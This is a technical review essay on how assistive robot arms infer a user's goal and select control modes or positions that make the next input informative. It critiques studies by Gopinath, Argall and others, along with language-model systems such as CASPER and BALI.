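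The gradient spread favors the sideways dimension here and may reverse the ranking, depending on the unit of distance, since a change in probability per metre is 100 times as large a number as the same change per centimetre. For rotations, the gradient is a change per unit of angle, so the total also depends on what angle counts as much as a metre. These effects matter little when the belief starts out even, as it did at the beginning of every trial in the 2020 study.

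Adding up the scores of a mode's dimensions is also questionable, because the sum ignores how likely the user is to use each one. A mode that combines forward–back with left–right gets full credit for left–right, even though users in that mode would push sideways only about one time in ten in the table scene. Gopinath and colleagues later replaced the whole score with mutual information, which weights each input by how likely the user is to give it.

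However the robot scores the modes, its choice can only be as good as the inference method in step 1. *Active Intent Disambiguation, Control Interpretation, and Arbitration for Assistive Robotics* (Gopinath, 2022) describes in detail the 2017 simulations, which compared two simple ways to measure confidence in a goal. One used only the distance from the gripper to the goal and gave zero confidence beyond 30 cm. The other measured how directly the user's command pointed toward the goal. The goals were spread mainly along two of the three dimensions, x and z, so a good method should nearly always choose one of those.

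| Dimension chosen, out of 2,000 gripper positions | Distance only | Direction of command |
|---|---|---|
| x | 579 | 1,711 |
| y | 615 | 93 |
| z | 446 | 196 |
| None | 360 | 0 |

The algorithm chose x or z 95% of the time when it used the direction of the command, and 51% of the time when it used distance alone. With distance alone, it could not choose at 360 positions.

Gopinath also tested a shortcut in the algorithm, which simulates motion along one dimension at a time even though a joystick user can push diagonally. At each of 500 positions, the simulation applied 100 random commands possible in the chosen mode and then recomputed the best mode. The best mode stayed the same 89% of the time with three goals and 86% with five.

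### Inference that fades during a pause

For the 2020 study, Gopinath and Argall replaced these simple measures with a new way to update the belief. They borrowed it from dynamic field theory, which models how activity in groups of neurons builds up and dies away. The probabilities p of the n goals change continuously:

rate of change of p = (1/τ) × (1/n − Pᵀp) + λ × σ(ξ)

The first term pulls every probability toward 1/n. P contains the probabilities that the user switches from one goal to another, and τ sets how slowly old evidence fades. In the second term, ξ is the evidence for each goal, λ lets evidence for one goal lower the probabilities of the others, and σ is an S-shaped function that limits how much any one piece of evidence counts. The evidence has three parts: how directly the user is steering toward the goal, how closely the user's rotation command matches the robot's own command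 for that goal, and how close the gripper is to it. After each step, the program adjusts the probabilities so that they stay between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

When the user gives no input, the first term dominates and the belief drifts back toward equal probabilities for all goals. In the simplest case, where P allows no changes of goal, a 90% belief in one of two goals falls to about 65% after a pause of length τ and to about 55% after a pause twice as long. A Bayesian update with uneven transition probabilities would instead drift toward particular goals. Fading also makes the 90% example above less likely, because the belief has time to even out while the user stops to think about modes.

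Gopinath and Argall tested the field-based method on 500 simulated trials with three to five goals. The simulated user steered roughly straight toward the current goal, some commands dropped out at random, and each trial had a longer stretch without any input. The field-based method ranked the right goal as most likely 87.46% of the time, compared with 87.43% for Bayesian updating and 59.15% for an older method that scores the whole path so far.

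We can learn little from the tie with Bayesian updating about how the two methods handle pauses, because the accuracy figures exclude the time when the user gave no input. The simulated user could change goals every five to eight time steps, in trials that averaged 615 steps, which probably explains much of the large gap to the older method. A method that uses the whole path so far does badly under those conditions, but a person reaching for a cup doesn't reconsider around a hundred times on the way.

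### The study with eight people

Before the full study, Argall described a pilot with four lab members in *Learning Control Sharing Strategies for Assistive Cyber-Physical Systems*. Trials that started in the most informative mode took fewer mode switches and less time than trials that started in a random mode. But the participants came from the group that had invented the method, and four people are too few to establish much.

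The 2020 study had eight participants, with a mean age of 31. Each used the joystick, which had five modes, and the head array, which had seven. In the simpler task, they moved the gripper to one of five objects on a table, at a set angle. In the harder task, they poured the contents of a cup into one of two containers and then put the cup down in one of two places. The target was assigned in both tasks.

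In the manual condition, participants made all the mode switches themselves. In the disambiguation condition, they could also press a button to ask for the most informative mode. They had to do this at least once per trial and could do it as often as they liked. The robot blended in help toward the most likely goal in both conditions, so the comparison isolates the request button and its effects. During about half an hour of training, the experimenters told participants that the mode selected by the button would help the robot work out their goal. Each participant then did three manual trials and five disambiguation trials for every combination of task and device.

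With the head array, people made significantly fewer button presses in the disambiguation condition, even counting the requests. With the joystick, they made significantly fewer switches by hand, but the requests offset this reduction. The reduction in button presses was larger in the pouring task. Neither completion time nor the robot's average share of control differed significantly between conditions. The robot's average share was 0.27 in the disambiguation condition and 0.25 in the manual condition.

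Gopinath and Argall suggest that people needed fewer presses because the robot helped more in the chosen mode, but the nearly equal shares of control do little to support this. A simpler explanation is that the request button shortened mode switching. On the head array, the user steps through the seven modes in a fixed order, so getting to another mode takes between one and six presses, or 3.5 on average if all the others are equally likely. A request takes one press. The informative mode is usually one in which the goals lie in different directions, and the user will need that mode at some point anyway. Jumping straight to it would save presses even if the robot learned nothing from the user's next input. The study could have tested this with a third condition in which the button led to the fastest mode, or to a random one.

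Success rates, however, were slightly higher in the manual condition. Participants completed 94 of 96 trials (97.9%) there and 148 of 160 (92.5%) in the disambiguation condition. Thirteen of the 14 failures were in the pouring task. If the two conditions were equally prone to failure, about 9 of the 14 would have fallen in the disambiguation trials, because there were more of them, but 12 did. The difference could easily be due to chance, but these results give no evidence that the method made the task more reliable.

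Participants nevertheless strongly preferred the disambiguation condition overall. On a 7-point scale, they gave an average of 4.88 to the statement that the chosen modes made the task easier and 5.00 to the statement that they liked operating the robot in those modes. All of them found the head array harder to use than the joystick, and all found the request button more useful with the head array. Only four of the eight called the disambiguation system user-friendly.

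One likely reason is that the robot took 2 to 2.5 seconds to compute the mode, about as long as many of Herlant and colleagues' participants took to switch by hand. Gopinath and Argall suggest computing the modes in advance and storing them in a table. Another reason may be that people didn't see why the robot had picked a particular mode. Participants often asked for a mode and then switched out of it by hand without giving any commands in it, so the robot got no evidence about the goal. Gopinath and Argall think these participants may not have understood how their commands could help the robot, and recommend more training and transparency. Participants may also have made some of these unused requests only because every trial had to include one.

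People made most of their requests early in a trial, when the robot had the least evidence about the goal. They spread their requests out more when using the head array, probably because the robot takes longer to get enough evidence from such a limited device.

### The maximum share of control at a belief of 28%

The near-identical shares of control are hard to interpret because a small rise in the robot's belief in one object was enough to give it its maximum share. With n goals, the robot's share rose from zero at a belief of 1.2/n to its 70% maximum at 1.4/n. For five objects, these thresholds were 0.24 and 0.28. Every trial began with a belief of 0.20 in each object, only eight percentage points below the upper threshold.

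With five goals, very little evidence is enough to bring the robot to its full share. If Bayesian updating starts from an even belief, a single input that is 1.6 times as likely under one goal as under each of the others raises that goal to 28%, which is enough. With two goals, the input would have to be 2.3 times as likely under one as under the other. If the probabilities are accurate, a robot that acts on a 28% belief is heading for the wrong object 72% of the time.

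The way the robot generated its own command made a wrong guess worse, because it treated the most likely goal as an attractor and all the other goals as repellers. If the user wanted the tissue box but the robot guessed the cup, the robot's part of the motion would pull toward the cup and push away from the tissue box, and the user would have 30% of the control to counter it.

The robot's share is therefore weak evidence of whether it had identified the user's goal. Because the two thresholds are so close together, the share would have been either zero or its maximum of 70% most of the time. If it was always one or the other, an average share of 0.25 means that it was at the maximum 36% of the time, and 0.27 means 39%. These percentages show how often some goal had a small lead. Gopinath and Argall don't report how often the leading goal was the one the participant had been told to reach,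 which is what an intent disambiguation method should improve.

The low thresholds also mean that the study may have missed a benefit. If a faint lead already brings the maximum help, a mode that produces a clear lead can't bring any more. Under Jain and Argall's rule, which requires a clear lead, the choice of mode might have visibly changed how much the robot helped and how soon. The thresholds are less likely to have caused the failed trials, since nearly all of those were in the pouring task, which had only two places to pour and two places to put the cup.

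### Other ways to reduce mode switching

Users of assistive robots still have to switch modes. In *Beyond Cybathlon* (2026), the operator of a four-legged robot uses one breath channel to switch between two modes for the gripper, and blows into another to switch to driving the robot's base. Two recent systems reduce the burden of switching modes without inferring which of several goals the user has.

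*LAMS* (Tao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to choose what each joystick direction does. When the user pauses for 1.5 seconds, the system sends the model a text description of where the arm and the relevant objects are, and the model picks the motions the user is most likely to need. Whenever the user corrects a choice, another language model turns the accumulated corrections into general rules for later use. Ten people used the system to pour water from a bottle and put a book on a shelf. By their third attempt, they needed 3.9 manual switches for the pouring (71% fewer than with ordinary fixed modes) and 3.3 for the book (64% fewer). The model was poor at telling some rotations apart, and chose correctly only 40% of the time when the user needed to turn the gripper left or right.

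Tao and colleagues object that Gopinath and Argall's method depends on recognizing the user's intent, which is an unsolved problem, and that Herlant and colleagues' search takes too long for an arm with many joints. Tao and colleagues' tasks don't show that a language model avoids the problem of recognizing intent, because there was only one bottle to pour from and one book to shelve. With both a cup and a tissue box on the table, the model would also have to infer which one the user wanted.

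Wang and colleagues similarly object that methods for assisting with mode switches rely on the user's intent or a list of possible goals, both of which are hard to obtain in practice. They redesigned the modes instead. In their main mode, tilting the joystick sideways turns the gripper to point in a new direction, and pushing the joystick forward moves the gripper in that direction. Compared with standard modes, the redesigned modes cut mode switches by 33%, pauses by 41% and completion time by 31%.

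Wang and colleagues didn't try to infer goals, but their design should make that easier. In the table scene, a user of this mode who wants the tissue box would normally turn the gripper to the right before driving forward, and one who wants the cup would turn it to the left. The informative input comes first because the user needs it to steer, so the robot doesn't have to impose a mode and leave the user to work out why.

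There are also positions from which no ordinary mode helps. Suppose the gripper is further to the left, so that the cup is 10 degrees to the right of straight ahead and the tissue box 30 degrees to the right, both at the same height and orientation. With a device like the head array, which signals only a direction along one dimension, a user who wants either object will push forward in the forward mode and right in the sideways mode. To get different inputs for the two goals, the robot would first have to move the gripper between them.

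## Moving the robot to where the next input says most

When no control mode separates the goals, for example when the gripper is to the left of both the cup and the tissue box, the robot has to move the gripper first. In 2022, Gopinath and colleagues extended intent disambiguation to such moves. Their robot can change its position, the control mode or both, so it needs a way to compare positions as well as modes.

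### Measuring what the next input will reveal

They compare the options by mutual information, which measures how much one uncertain quantity reveals, on average, about another. Here the two quantities are the user's next input u and the goal g. In situation s, the mutual information is

I = H(u | s) − H(u | s, g)

H is entropy again. The first term measures how hard the next input is to predict from the robot's current belief, and the second measures how hard it would still be to predict if the robot knew the goal. With base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits, and one bit is just enough to decide between two equally likely goals. *LIMIT* (2023) uses the same formula to design interfaces that convey hidden information to people. It notes that the result is largest when every input is equally likely beforehand but the hidden information determines which one the person gives.

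Suppose two goals are equally likely, one directly above the gripper and one directly below it. In a mode that only moves the gripper left and right, the user's input doesn't depend on the goal, so the two terms are equal and the input carries 0 bits about the goal. In a mode that moves the gripper up and down, suppose the user pushes toward the goal nine times out of ten. Up and down are equally likely before the goal is known, so the first term is 1 bit. For a known goal the split is 90 to 10, so the second term is 0.47 bits and the input carries 0.53 bits.

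Now suppose the device also flips one input in five. The robot registers the right direction if the user pushes correctly and the device works (0.9 × 0.8), or if the user pushes the wrong way and the device flips the push (0.1 × 0.2). The total probability is 74%, and the information falls to 0.17 bits, two-thirds less than the robot would get from the input if the device never flipped it.

Mutual information replaces the heuristic score that Gopinath and Argall used to choose control modes, which didn't weight each input by how likely the user is to give it. In the table scene, when the robot considers the goals equally likely, the next input carries about 0.02 bits in the original mode, where users push forward nine times out of ten, and 0.17 bits in the sideways mode. Mutual information is zero whenever the input can't change the robot's belief. For example, if the robot already gives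 the tissue box a 90% probability, a forward–back mode scores 0 bits and a left–right mode scores 0.06, whereas the short-term part of the old score ranked forward–back higher.

*BIGnav* (Liu, d'Oliveira and colleagues, 2017) had already used the same measure on a computer screen to help people find places on large maps. After each command to move or zoom, the program shows the view in which the user's next command should reveal most about the place they are looking for. In a worked example with 50 islands, the uncertainty starts at 5.64 bits. The first two commands remove 0.99 and 1.29 bits, and the user reaches the right island in four steps. In an experiment with 16 people, *BIGnav* was significantly faster than ordinary panning and zooming, though its designers acknowledge that it increases cognitive load. A method for moving a robot arm must also account for the time the arm takes to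 reach a new position and the need to get there without knocking anything over.

### Intended and measured inputs

The device that flips one input in five is a simple case of a more general problem. The robot observes what the device measured, which may differ from what the user intended. The 2022 method deals with this through a user model from the 2020 sip-and-puff study by Gopinath and colleagues. The model has three parts:

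1. P(a | s, g) is the probability that a user with goal g wants to take action a, such as moving up or changing modes.
2. P(intended | a) is the probability that the user tries a particular breath to produce that action.
3. P(measured | intended) is the probability that the device registers a particular breath when the user attempts another, or the same one.

The probability of a measured input for a given goal is then

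P(measured | s, g) = Σ P(measured | intended) × P(intended | a) × P(a | s, g)

where the sum runs over every action and every intended breath. The robot uses this probability both to update its belief and to calculate mutual information.

Breaths can be assigned so that a soft puff moves the robot in the positive direction, a soft sip moves it in the negative direction, and a hard puff or sip changes the mode. Someone who wants to move up but puffs too hard changes the mode instead. A robot that assumes the change was intentional could treat it as evidence for a goal that requires motion in another mode.

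Ignoring such errors also makes a robot overconfident. Suppose it assumes that 90% of inputs point toward the user's goal when only 74% do. Two pushes toward the same goal then raise its belief in that goal from 50% to 99%, when it should rise only to 89%.

Gopinath and colleagues measured the second and third parts of the model separately for each person. For the second, they showed participants a picture of an action and asked which breath would produce it. For the third, they named a breath, such as "Soft Puff", and asked participants to produce it through the tube. The first part is harder to measure, so they assumed that users follow the best plan for their goal except for a small fraction of random actions. The best plan keeps both the distance and the number of mode switches low.

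In the 2020 study, ten people steered a simulated robot along set paths. When the system was confident that an input was a mistake, it either blocked the input or replaced it with the one the user had probably intended. Replacing mistakes led to the shortest trials and significantly more successes. Blocking them also reduced mode switches, but trials took longer than with no help, perhaps because people had to stop and find the right input. The model therefore seems to capture real mistakes. But the system had a good idea of what each person was trying to do because the path was set in advance, and inferring an unknown goal from the same inputs is harder.

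### Balancing information and distance

A candidate state is a position together with a control mode. The 2022 method gives it the score

D(s) = I(s) − λ × Σ b(g) × (distance from s to g)

and picks the state with the highest score. The second term favors states close to the likely goals. Without it, the robot would have no basis for choosing when every nearby state offers the same information, which may be none. With two equally likely goals, the average distance is smallest, and constant, along the straight line between them. The term therefore pulls the robot in between the goals, where inputs are often informative.

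In the study, Gopinath and colleagues set λ to 1, so one unit of distance counts as much as one bit of information and the distance term can do more than break ties. The system would choose an uninformative state over one that offers 0.53 bits if the uninformative state were 0.6 units closer to the goals on average. Information will usually decide the choice if the unit is the width of the whole workspace, and distance usually will if it is a single grid square.

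Gopinath's June 2022 dissertation shows the information term alone (λ = 0) on a grid with three goals and two modes, horizontal and vertical. In many states outside the area that contains the goals, the score is zero because the user would do the same thing whatever the goal. In the vertical mode, the best states are in the same row as one of the goals. From there, moving up indicates a second goal, moving down indicates the third, and switching to the horizontal mode indicates the goal in that row. If the user is perfectly reliable, that single input would identify the goal, providing 1.58 bits of information if all three goals start out equally likely. A mode switch, which is usually just extra work for the user, can therefore be informative too.

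Gopinath and colleagues also checked the score in 100 simulations with between 3 and 30 goals. It always picked the state where one more input would produce the largest expected gap between the two most likely goals. But both calculations depend on the same user model, so their agreement doesn't show that real people behave as the model predicts.

### Taking turns

The user goes first. During the user's turn, the robot updates its belief after each input and blends in help toward the most likely goal. Once the user has started giving commands, the robot takes its turn when they pause for about 1.5 to 2 seconds, and it follows the entropy rule described earlier. If its belief is too uncertain, it moves to the nearby state with the highest score D(s). Otherwise, it moves some distance toward the inferred goal without changing the mode.

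Once the robot reaches its target state, the user takes the next turn and can wait as long as they like before giving a command.

Gopinath and colleagues give two reasons for taking turns. Blending the user's and the robot's commands makes it hard for the user to tell which part of the motion comes from the robot, whereas a robot that moves alone shows its strategy more clearly. Taking turns also lets the user rest, which matters with a device as tiring as a sip-and-puff tube. A third advantage is that the robot can use the user's pauses to prepare for a more informative input.

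### The study with nine people

Nine people used a sip-and-puff device to steer a simulated robot around a screen. The robot had separate control modes for moving horizontally, moving vertically and rotating. Each trial had three or four possible goals, with the participant's target marked in red. The robot started on the opposite side of the screen from the goals. Each person did 48 trials (432 in total), half with each of two robots.

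The informative robot followed the method above, but could only choose states within a three-by-three block of grid squares around its position. On its turn, the comparison robot always moved toward the most likely goal, or toward the average position of the goals tied for most likely. It moved a random distance within a block of the same size. Both robots used the same inference method, turns and blended help.

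This comparison is more useful than the one in Brooks and Szafir's study, where information gathering and ordinary help each had advantages. Participants did better with the informative robot on most measured outcomes.

| Measure | Result with the informative robot |
|---|---|
| Mode switches made by the user | Fewer (p < 0.01) |
| Fraction of trial time spent operating the robot | Lower (p < 0.001) |
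| Number of user turns | Fewer (p < 0.001) |
| Completion time | Shorter (p < 0.05) |
| Strength of help toward the right goal | Higher (p < 0.01) |
| Fraction of time with help toward the right goal | No significant difference |
| Successful trials | 93.05%, against 90.2% |
| Workload score | 32.75, against 34.45 (not significant) |

The success rates correspond to about 201 and 195 of 216 trials, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The p-values are less reliable than they look, because Gopinath and colleagues used a test for independent groups even though the data for both robots came from the same nine people.

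The shorter completion times suggest a benefit, but we can't tell how much of it came from better information about the goal. The informative robot could change the control mode during its turn, and the study counted only the switches that users made. Gopinath and colleagues describe no mode switches by the comparison robot. If the informative robot selected a mode that the user needed anyway, it would have saved a switch and some time even without learning anything from the next input. A comparison robot that switched to the mode with the fastest route to the most likely goal would help separate the effect of better information from the effect of saved switches.

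The stronger help is also less informative than it seems because, as in Gopinath and Argall's study of control modes, a small lead for one goal was enough to bring the maximum help. The robot's share of control rose from zero at a belief of 1.1/n to its maximum of 80% at 1.2/n, where n is the number of goals, so with three goals it reached the maximum at a belief of 40%. Strength of help was the robot's average share of control while it was helping with the right goal. That average could fall below 80% only if the belief was sometimes between 37% and 40% with three goals, or between 27.5% and 30% with four. A higher average means the belief was in this range for less time, but it doesn't show that the robot had become nearly certain of the goal.

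In one example from Gopinath and colleagues, the robot assigned equal probability to two goals until it moved to an informative state. The probability of the right goal then jumped during the user's next turn, and jumped again after a later move of the same kind. This is how the method should work, though one trial can't show how often it worked this way.

The participants' ratings were mixed. They thought the informative robot was better at figuring out where they wanted to go, but that the comparison robot was better at helping them move toward the goal. This is probably because the comparison robot's help was easier to see. It moved toward a goal on every turn, while the informative robot sometimes moved to a place that was useful only because the user's next input there would make their goal clearer. Participants couldn't tell how long the trial would have taken without this detour.

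Gopinath and colleagues recommend training users so they know what to expect from the robot. They call the robot's moves nudges, a term from behavioral economics for changes to the setting in which people make choices. In the dissertation, Gopinath suggests the method might work better if users knew when the robot was nudging them. The dissertation reports the same nine-person study and adds no test with more people or with a physical arm.

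### What the user model has to get right

To compare states, the robot has to predict what the user would do in each one for every possible goal, even in states the user has never been in. Gopinath and colleagues conclude that an approximate model is good enough to find reasonably informative states, and they expect models learned from large amounts of data to do better. But the task suited their approximation, because participants had one marked goal and had practiced steering, and the experimenters had measured how they used the device shortly before the task.

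At home, errors in the model could matter more for this method than for ordinary goal inference. In the example with three goals, the robot treats a switch to the horizontal mode as evidence for the goal in its row. But some people might switch because they prefer to do the horizontal part of any trip first. Because the robot had moved to a state chosen to separate the goals clearly, it would draw a confident but wrong conclusion from the switch.

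The model of the device can also become outdated. Fatigue and saliva in the tube change how often a soft puff registers as a hard one, so error rates measured in the morning may be too low by the evening. As the earlier calculation shows, a robot that underestimates the error rate becomes too confident after only a couple of inputs. It would also overestimate how much it could learn by moving.

*Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* points out that users may also switch goals frequently or give commands unrelated to the task. The update rule in the 2022 method can include a transition term like Jain and Argall's, but the study's participants kept the same assigned goal throughout each trial. Unrelated commands are harder to handle because the user model allows for them only through its small fraction of random actions.

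### Looking one input ahead

The robot here calculates mutual information only for the user's next input. This keeps the calculation manageable but can lead to poor choices in two ways.

First, there may be no informative state within reach. If the robot is far from the goals and to one side of them, the user may make the same next movement whichever goal they want, and this may be true in every surrounding grid square. The distance term then determines where the robot goes, even if a state two or three moves away would be very informative. Trials in the study began on the far side of the screen from the goals, so this may have happened on some early turns, when the belief was least certain. The rotation mode could still have helped if the goals required turns in different directions.

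Second, the score doesn't count the effort the user has to make afterward. The user may have to switch back to the previous mode to finish the trip, as with an early switch to the sideways mode in the table scene.

Gopinath and colleagues mention planning over several inputs as a possible improvement, though it would take more computation. They also suggest letting the robot choose from the whole workspace instead of a small neighborhood. This could reduce the number of turns, but a long move might feel to users like the robot taking over rather than making a small adjustment, so the researchers propose letting users choose the range.

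### Turns the user cannot interrupt

Once the robot starts its turn, the user has to wait until it finishes. In the study, the moves were short and the robot was a shape on a screen. With a real arm, the user might see that it was about to hit a glass or was heading for the wrong object, and have no way to stop it within the protocol.

The handover rule makes this more likely to be a problem because the robot treats a pause of about two seconds as permission to move. Users of these arms pause often, and one who stops mid-turn to think or clear the tube would hand over control without meaning to.

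Complaints about other shared-autonomy systems suggest that users might dislike a robot that ignores all inputs until it has finished moving. When Fu and colleagues had 12 people compare several systems, participants said that one "often resisted their inputs" and that another "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal". Eight of the 12 gave the lowest ranking to the system that resisted their inputs. These systems did not use fixed turns, so the evidence is indirect.

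An interruption would also be useful evidence, but the protocol can't use it. A user who tries to stop the robot as it heads for the cup probably doesn't want the cup. A sip-and-puff device could send a stop signal without another button, since its four signals do nothing during the robot's turn and any of them could end that turn. Some stops would be accidental, but the robot already has an estimate of how often each user sips or puffs by mistake.

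## Asking the user, and goals outside a fixed list

A user can also answer questions through a sip-and-puff tube. The robot can ask "The tissue box?" and take a puff as yes and a sip as no, instead of moving the gripper between the cup and the tissue box to see which way the user pushes. Like a probing motion, the question is an information-gathering action, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how much the answer would save.

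Asking the user a question avoids the risk of moving the gripper away from the goal or knocking over a glass, but it makes no progress toward the goal, and the user has to stop steering, work out what the robot means and reply. Gopinath and Argall mention laser pointers, click interfaces and natural language as ways for users to state a goal. They relied on control commands alone to keep the assistance inexpensive and as close as possible to ordinary manual control.

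How much an answer narrows down the goal depends on the question and the input device. With five equally likely objects on the table, the robot needs 2.32 bits to identify the goal. The answer to "Which one?" could supply all of them, but only if the user can speak or point. The answer to "Is it the tissue box?" supplies 0.72 bits on average, and a robot that asks about one object at a time needs an average of 2.8 questions. If the user answers through a tube that registers one input in five as its opposite, a yes or no about two equally likely objects carries 0.28 bits instead of 1. That is still more than the 0.17 bits from a push on the same device by a user who pushes toward the goal nine times out of ten.

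### When the user wants something else

If the user answers no to both the cup and the tissue box, the robot learns that its list is incomplete. A robot that relies on the joystick may never find out. Suppose the user keeps pushing right because they want a pair of glasses that lies 60 degrees to the right and isn't on the list. In the original mode of the table scene, the probability of five pushes to the right in a row is about three in a million if the goal is the tissue box, and even lower if it is the cup. But Bayes' rule compares the listed goals only with each other, so without a transition term, and with the angles held fixed, the belief in the tissue box rises above 99%.

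Methods that choose a control mode or a gripper position can make this worse, because they can only compare goals whose positions they already know. If the user wants the glasses but they aren't on the list, the robot picks the mode or position in which the user's next push will best distinguish the cup from the tissue box. That push then makes the robot confident in one of these wrong goals sooner.

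Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, reproduced the problem with a simulated arm on the best path to an unlisted goal. The belief in one of the listed goals quickly went to 1. Under a rule that ties the robot's share of control to its belief, the user would have had no control left. Their remedy is to estimate β, which measures how closely the user's inputs follow a goal's scores, separately for each goal:

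β = t × k / (2 × (λ + extra cost))

Here t is the number of time steps so far, k is the number of dimensions in a command, and λ is a constant that stops the estimate from growing without limit. The extra cost is how much worse the user's path so far has made the trip to that goal, compared with the best path. The user has 1/β of the control, or all of it when β is below 1. After ten steps in three dimensions, β is 3 if λ and the extra cost add up to 5, so the user keeps a third of the control. If they add up to 30, β is 0.5 and the user keeps all of it. When β is low for every listed goal, the robot asks for demonstrations of the new goal.

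Eleven people tried this with a keyboard and a simulated arm. On unlisted tasks, they made smaller errors with less effort than when the robot blended in help toward the goal it considered most likely, and did about as well as with no help. After they had demonstrated each new task five times, they also needed less effort with the robot's help than without it. Zurek and colleagues warn that a very unsteady user with a listed goal can look like someone pursuing a new one. The robot would then withdraw its help from the people who have the most trouble steering.

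### Asking for confirmation

Demonstrations add one goal at a time. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 instead propose goals that nobody listed in advance, using language models or vision-language models, which also take images as input.

*CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for a wheeled robot with two arms. While the user steers, a vision-language model lists possible goals, each of which pairs a skill with an object, such as picking up a pasta jar. The model is instructed to leave out tasks the robot has already done and objects too far away to handle. A second model then receives recent camera images, with the gripper highlighted and an arrow showing its motion, and picks one goal from the list. The system runs the second model several times in parallel and suggests a goal aloud only if enough of the answers agree. The user presses one key to accept or another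 to refuse. If the user accepts, the robot carries out the whole skill by itself. The objects don't come from a fixed list, but the robot has only eight skills.

Thirteen able-bodied people used CASPER for three tasks that involved several choices, such as which jar to take and which container to pour it into. They completed 88.9% of the tasks with CASPER, 76.4% by manual control, and 45.0% and 40.3% with two older inference methods. The older methods used the same robot skills, so most of their shortfall probably came from wrong guesses about the goal. In one offline test, the older methods had the robot pour pasta into a box of sweetener because the gripper had moved closer to it, while CASPER chose the pan. CASPER's choice reflects a common-sense prior about what people usually do, which would make it less likely to guess correctly for a user who wanted the pasta in a vase for a craft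 project.

CASPER asks the user when it is already fairly sure of the goal, so the answer provides less information than it would if CASPER were unsure. At 90% confidence, a reliable yes or no provides 0.47 bits on average, compared with 1 bit at 50%. The question is meant to catch the remaining mistakes before the robot takes over for an entire step. It can't catch errors the robot makes while carrying out the task. One participant reported that the robot knew the goal but sometimes failed at the task and ended up in a state that was harder to control.

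*I See What You Want* (Jia, Qu and colleagues, 2026) doesn't use a skill list. Its model infers the current action and its purpose from the teleoperation and writes a short description of both, such as picking up an apple to put it on a plate. If the operator approves the stated purpose, a learned control program continues the task. In five tasks with five trials each, operators spent 34.6% less time steering than when GPT-4o did the inference. The description can name any goal, but the researchers trained the control program on demonstrations of these five tasks. The model also doesn't provide a calibrated confidence, so the robot can't determine when another question would be worthwhile.

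### Asking when the goal is unclear

*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) presents BALI, a system that asks the user when it is uncertain. The person and the robot take turns cooking and each controls their own actions, so BALI isn't a shared-autonomy system in the strict sense. The person states a preference, such as a quick Italian dinner, and starts to cook. A language model lists dishes that fit what the person has said and done so far, scores them, and revises the list after every step.

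The robot asks a question when

H > C × log n

where H is the entropy of its belief, n is the number of dishes on the list, and C is the cost of interrupting. C is highest just after a question and falls steadily to a minimum. Dividing both sides by log n turns the left side into the scaled entropy Ĥ in Genua and colleagues' controller. Suppose C falls from 0.9 to 0.5 over ten steps. With two dishes and a 74% belief in one of them, Ĥ is 0.83 and the robot asks again after two steps. At 90%, Ĥ is 0.47 and it doesn't ask. The rule looks only at how uncertain the robot is, so it can trigger a question even when none of the available questions would help much.

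The robot works out what it would believe after each possible answer to a question, and asks the question with the largest expected drop in entropy. For simplicity, Ghose and colleagues treat all answers as equally likely, which can favor the wrong question. Suppose there are ten equally likely dishes and only one is cold. Asking "Warm or chilled?" has a 90% chance of ruling out just the cold dish, so the expected drop is only 0.47 bits. If both answers are treated as equally likely, and the probabilities in each resulting belief sum to one, the calculated drop is 1.74 bits. The robot would then choose this question over one that splits the dishes five and five, which has a true expected drop of 1 bit.

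The main test was 967 simulated meals, in which a cook followed one of 30 recipes unknown to the robot. A mistake is a step the recipe didn't need.

| Method | Mistakes per meal | Right dish ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with stated preferences only | 11.4 to 13.1 | 45% to 56% |
| Inference from dialogue only | 13.4 | 57% |
| Inference from actions only | 11.8 | 50% |
| BALI without questions | 4.9 | 58% |
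| BALI with questions | 3.1 to 4.1 | 75% to 79% |

The ranges cover a smaller and a larger language model. Most of the reduction in mistakes came from combining words with actions and planning ahead, before the robot asked anything. The questions, about two per meal, mainly improved the robot's guess at the dish. Ghose and colleagues also report that the last wrong guess came, on average, within the first 7% of the meal. That can't be right if the top guess was wrong at least 21% of the time.

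These results give little evidence about whether people would find the questions worth the interruption, because the cook was simulated and the designers set the penalty for asking. Ghose and colleagues also ran three trials with people from their research group, in which the robot took 12 to 14 seconds to work out each step. It asked one participant whether they would use the pan or the bowl. The answer helped it recognize that they were making a salad, but it still made one move that the participant marked as a mistake.

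### Proposing goals without asking

Fu and colleagues' robot never asks. A language model receives a text description of the scene and the goals that the user has already completed or rejected, and proposes new ones in many parallel runs. The program groups proposals that mean the same thing and estimates how complete the list is:

coverage = 1 − (goals proposed only once) / (all proposals)

It stops when coverage reaches 95%, for example when only one of 20 proposals has no duplicate among the others. Coverage is the estimated chance that the model's next proposal is already on the list. The chance that the user's goal is on the list may be much lower, because coverage doesn't account for goals the model never proposes.

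Each goal on the list starts with a probability based on how often the language model proposed it. The joystick inputs then raise or lower that probability, depending on how well they match the motion the robot would make for the goal. This is the particle filter in the system's name, a changing set of guesses, each with a weight that the evidence updates. When a goal's probability is above 80%, the robot helps, but only with a 10% share of control, so the user can easily override it. If the user's input points more than 90 degrees away from the motion for every proposed goal, the robot gives no help and the language model takes this into account in its next proposals. That check would miss the user who wants the glasses, because they are only 50 degrees from the direction to the tissue box, so the robot's small share of control protects that user better.

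When the robot already had relevant skills, the 12 participants succeeded more often and finished sooner with this system than with CASPER. Their success rate and total time were similar to those with manual control, but they spent less time using the joystick. On tasks where the robot started with no skills, it learned from their steering, and every participant succeeded by the third attempt.

CASPER was also the system that participants said kept interrupting with wrong guesses. In the earlier study, one user said it never misunderstood them. Fu and colleagues ran it on a different model from the original, which may explain part of the difference. How much of a burden confirmation requests are depends heavily on how often the guesses are right. If each suggestion has a 90% chance of being right, the user hears an average of 1.1 suggestions per step. At 50%, the user hears an average of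 two and has to refuse one of them.

### Suggestions that keep changing

The goal a model ranks highest can also change from moment to moment while the user's goal stays the same. Du, Bowman and Zhang (2026), in *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control*, had a vision-language model repeatedly score five fixed instructions as a person steered a small robot arm. In one recording, the top instruction switched 24 times. They then combined each new set of scores with the previous belief, using a transition term like Jain and Argall's that gave the instruction a 90% chance of staying the same and a 2.5% chance of changing to each of the others. This reduced the number of switches to two.

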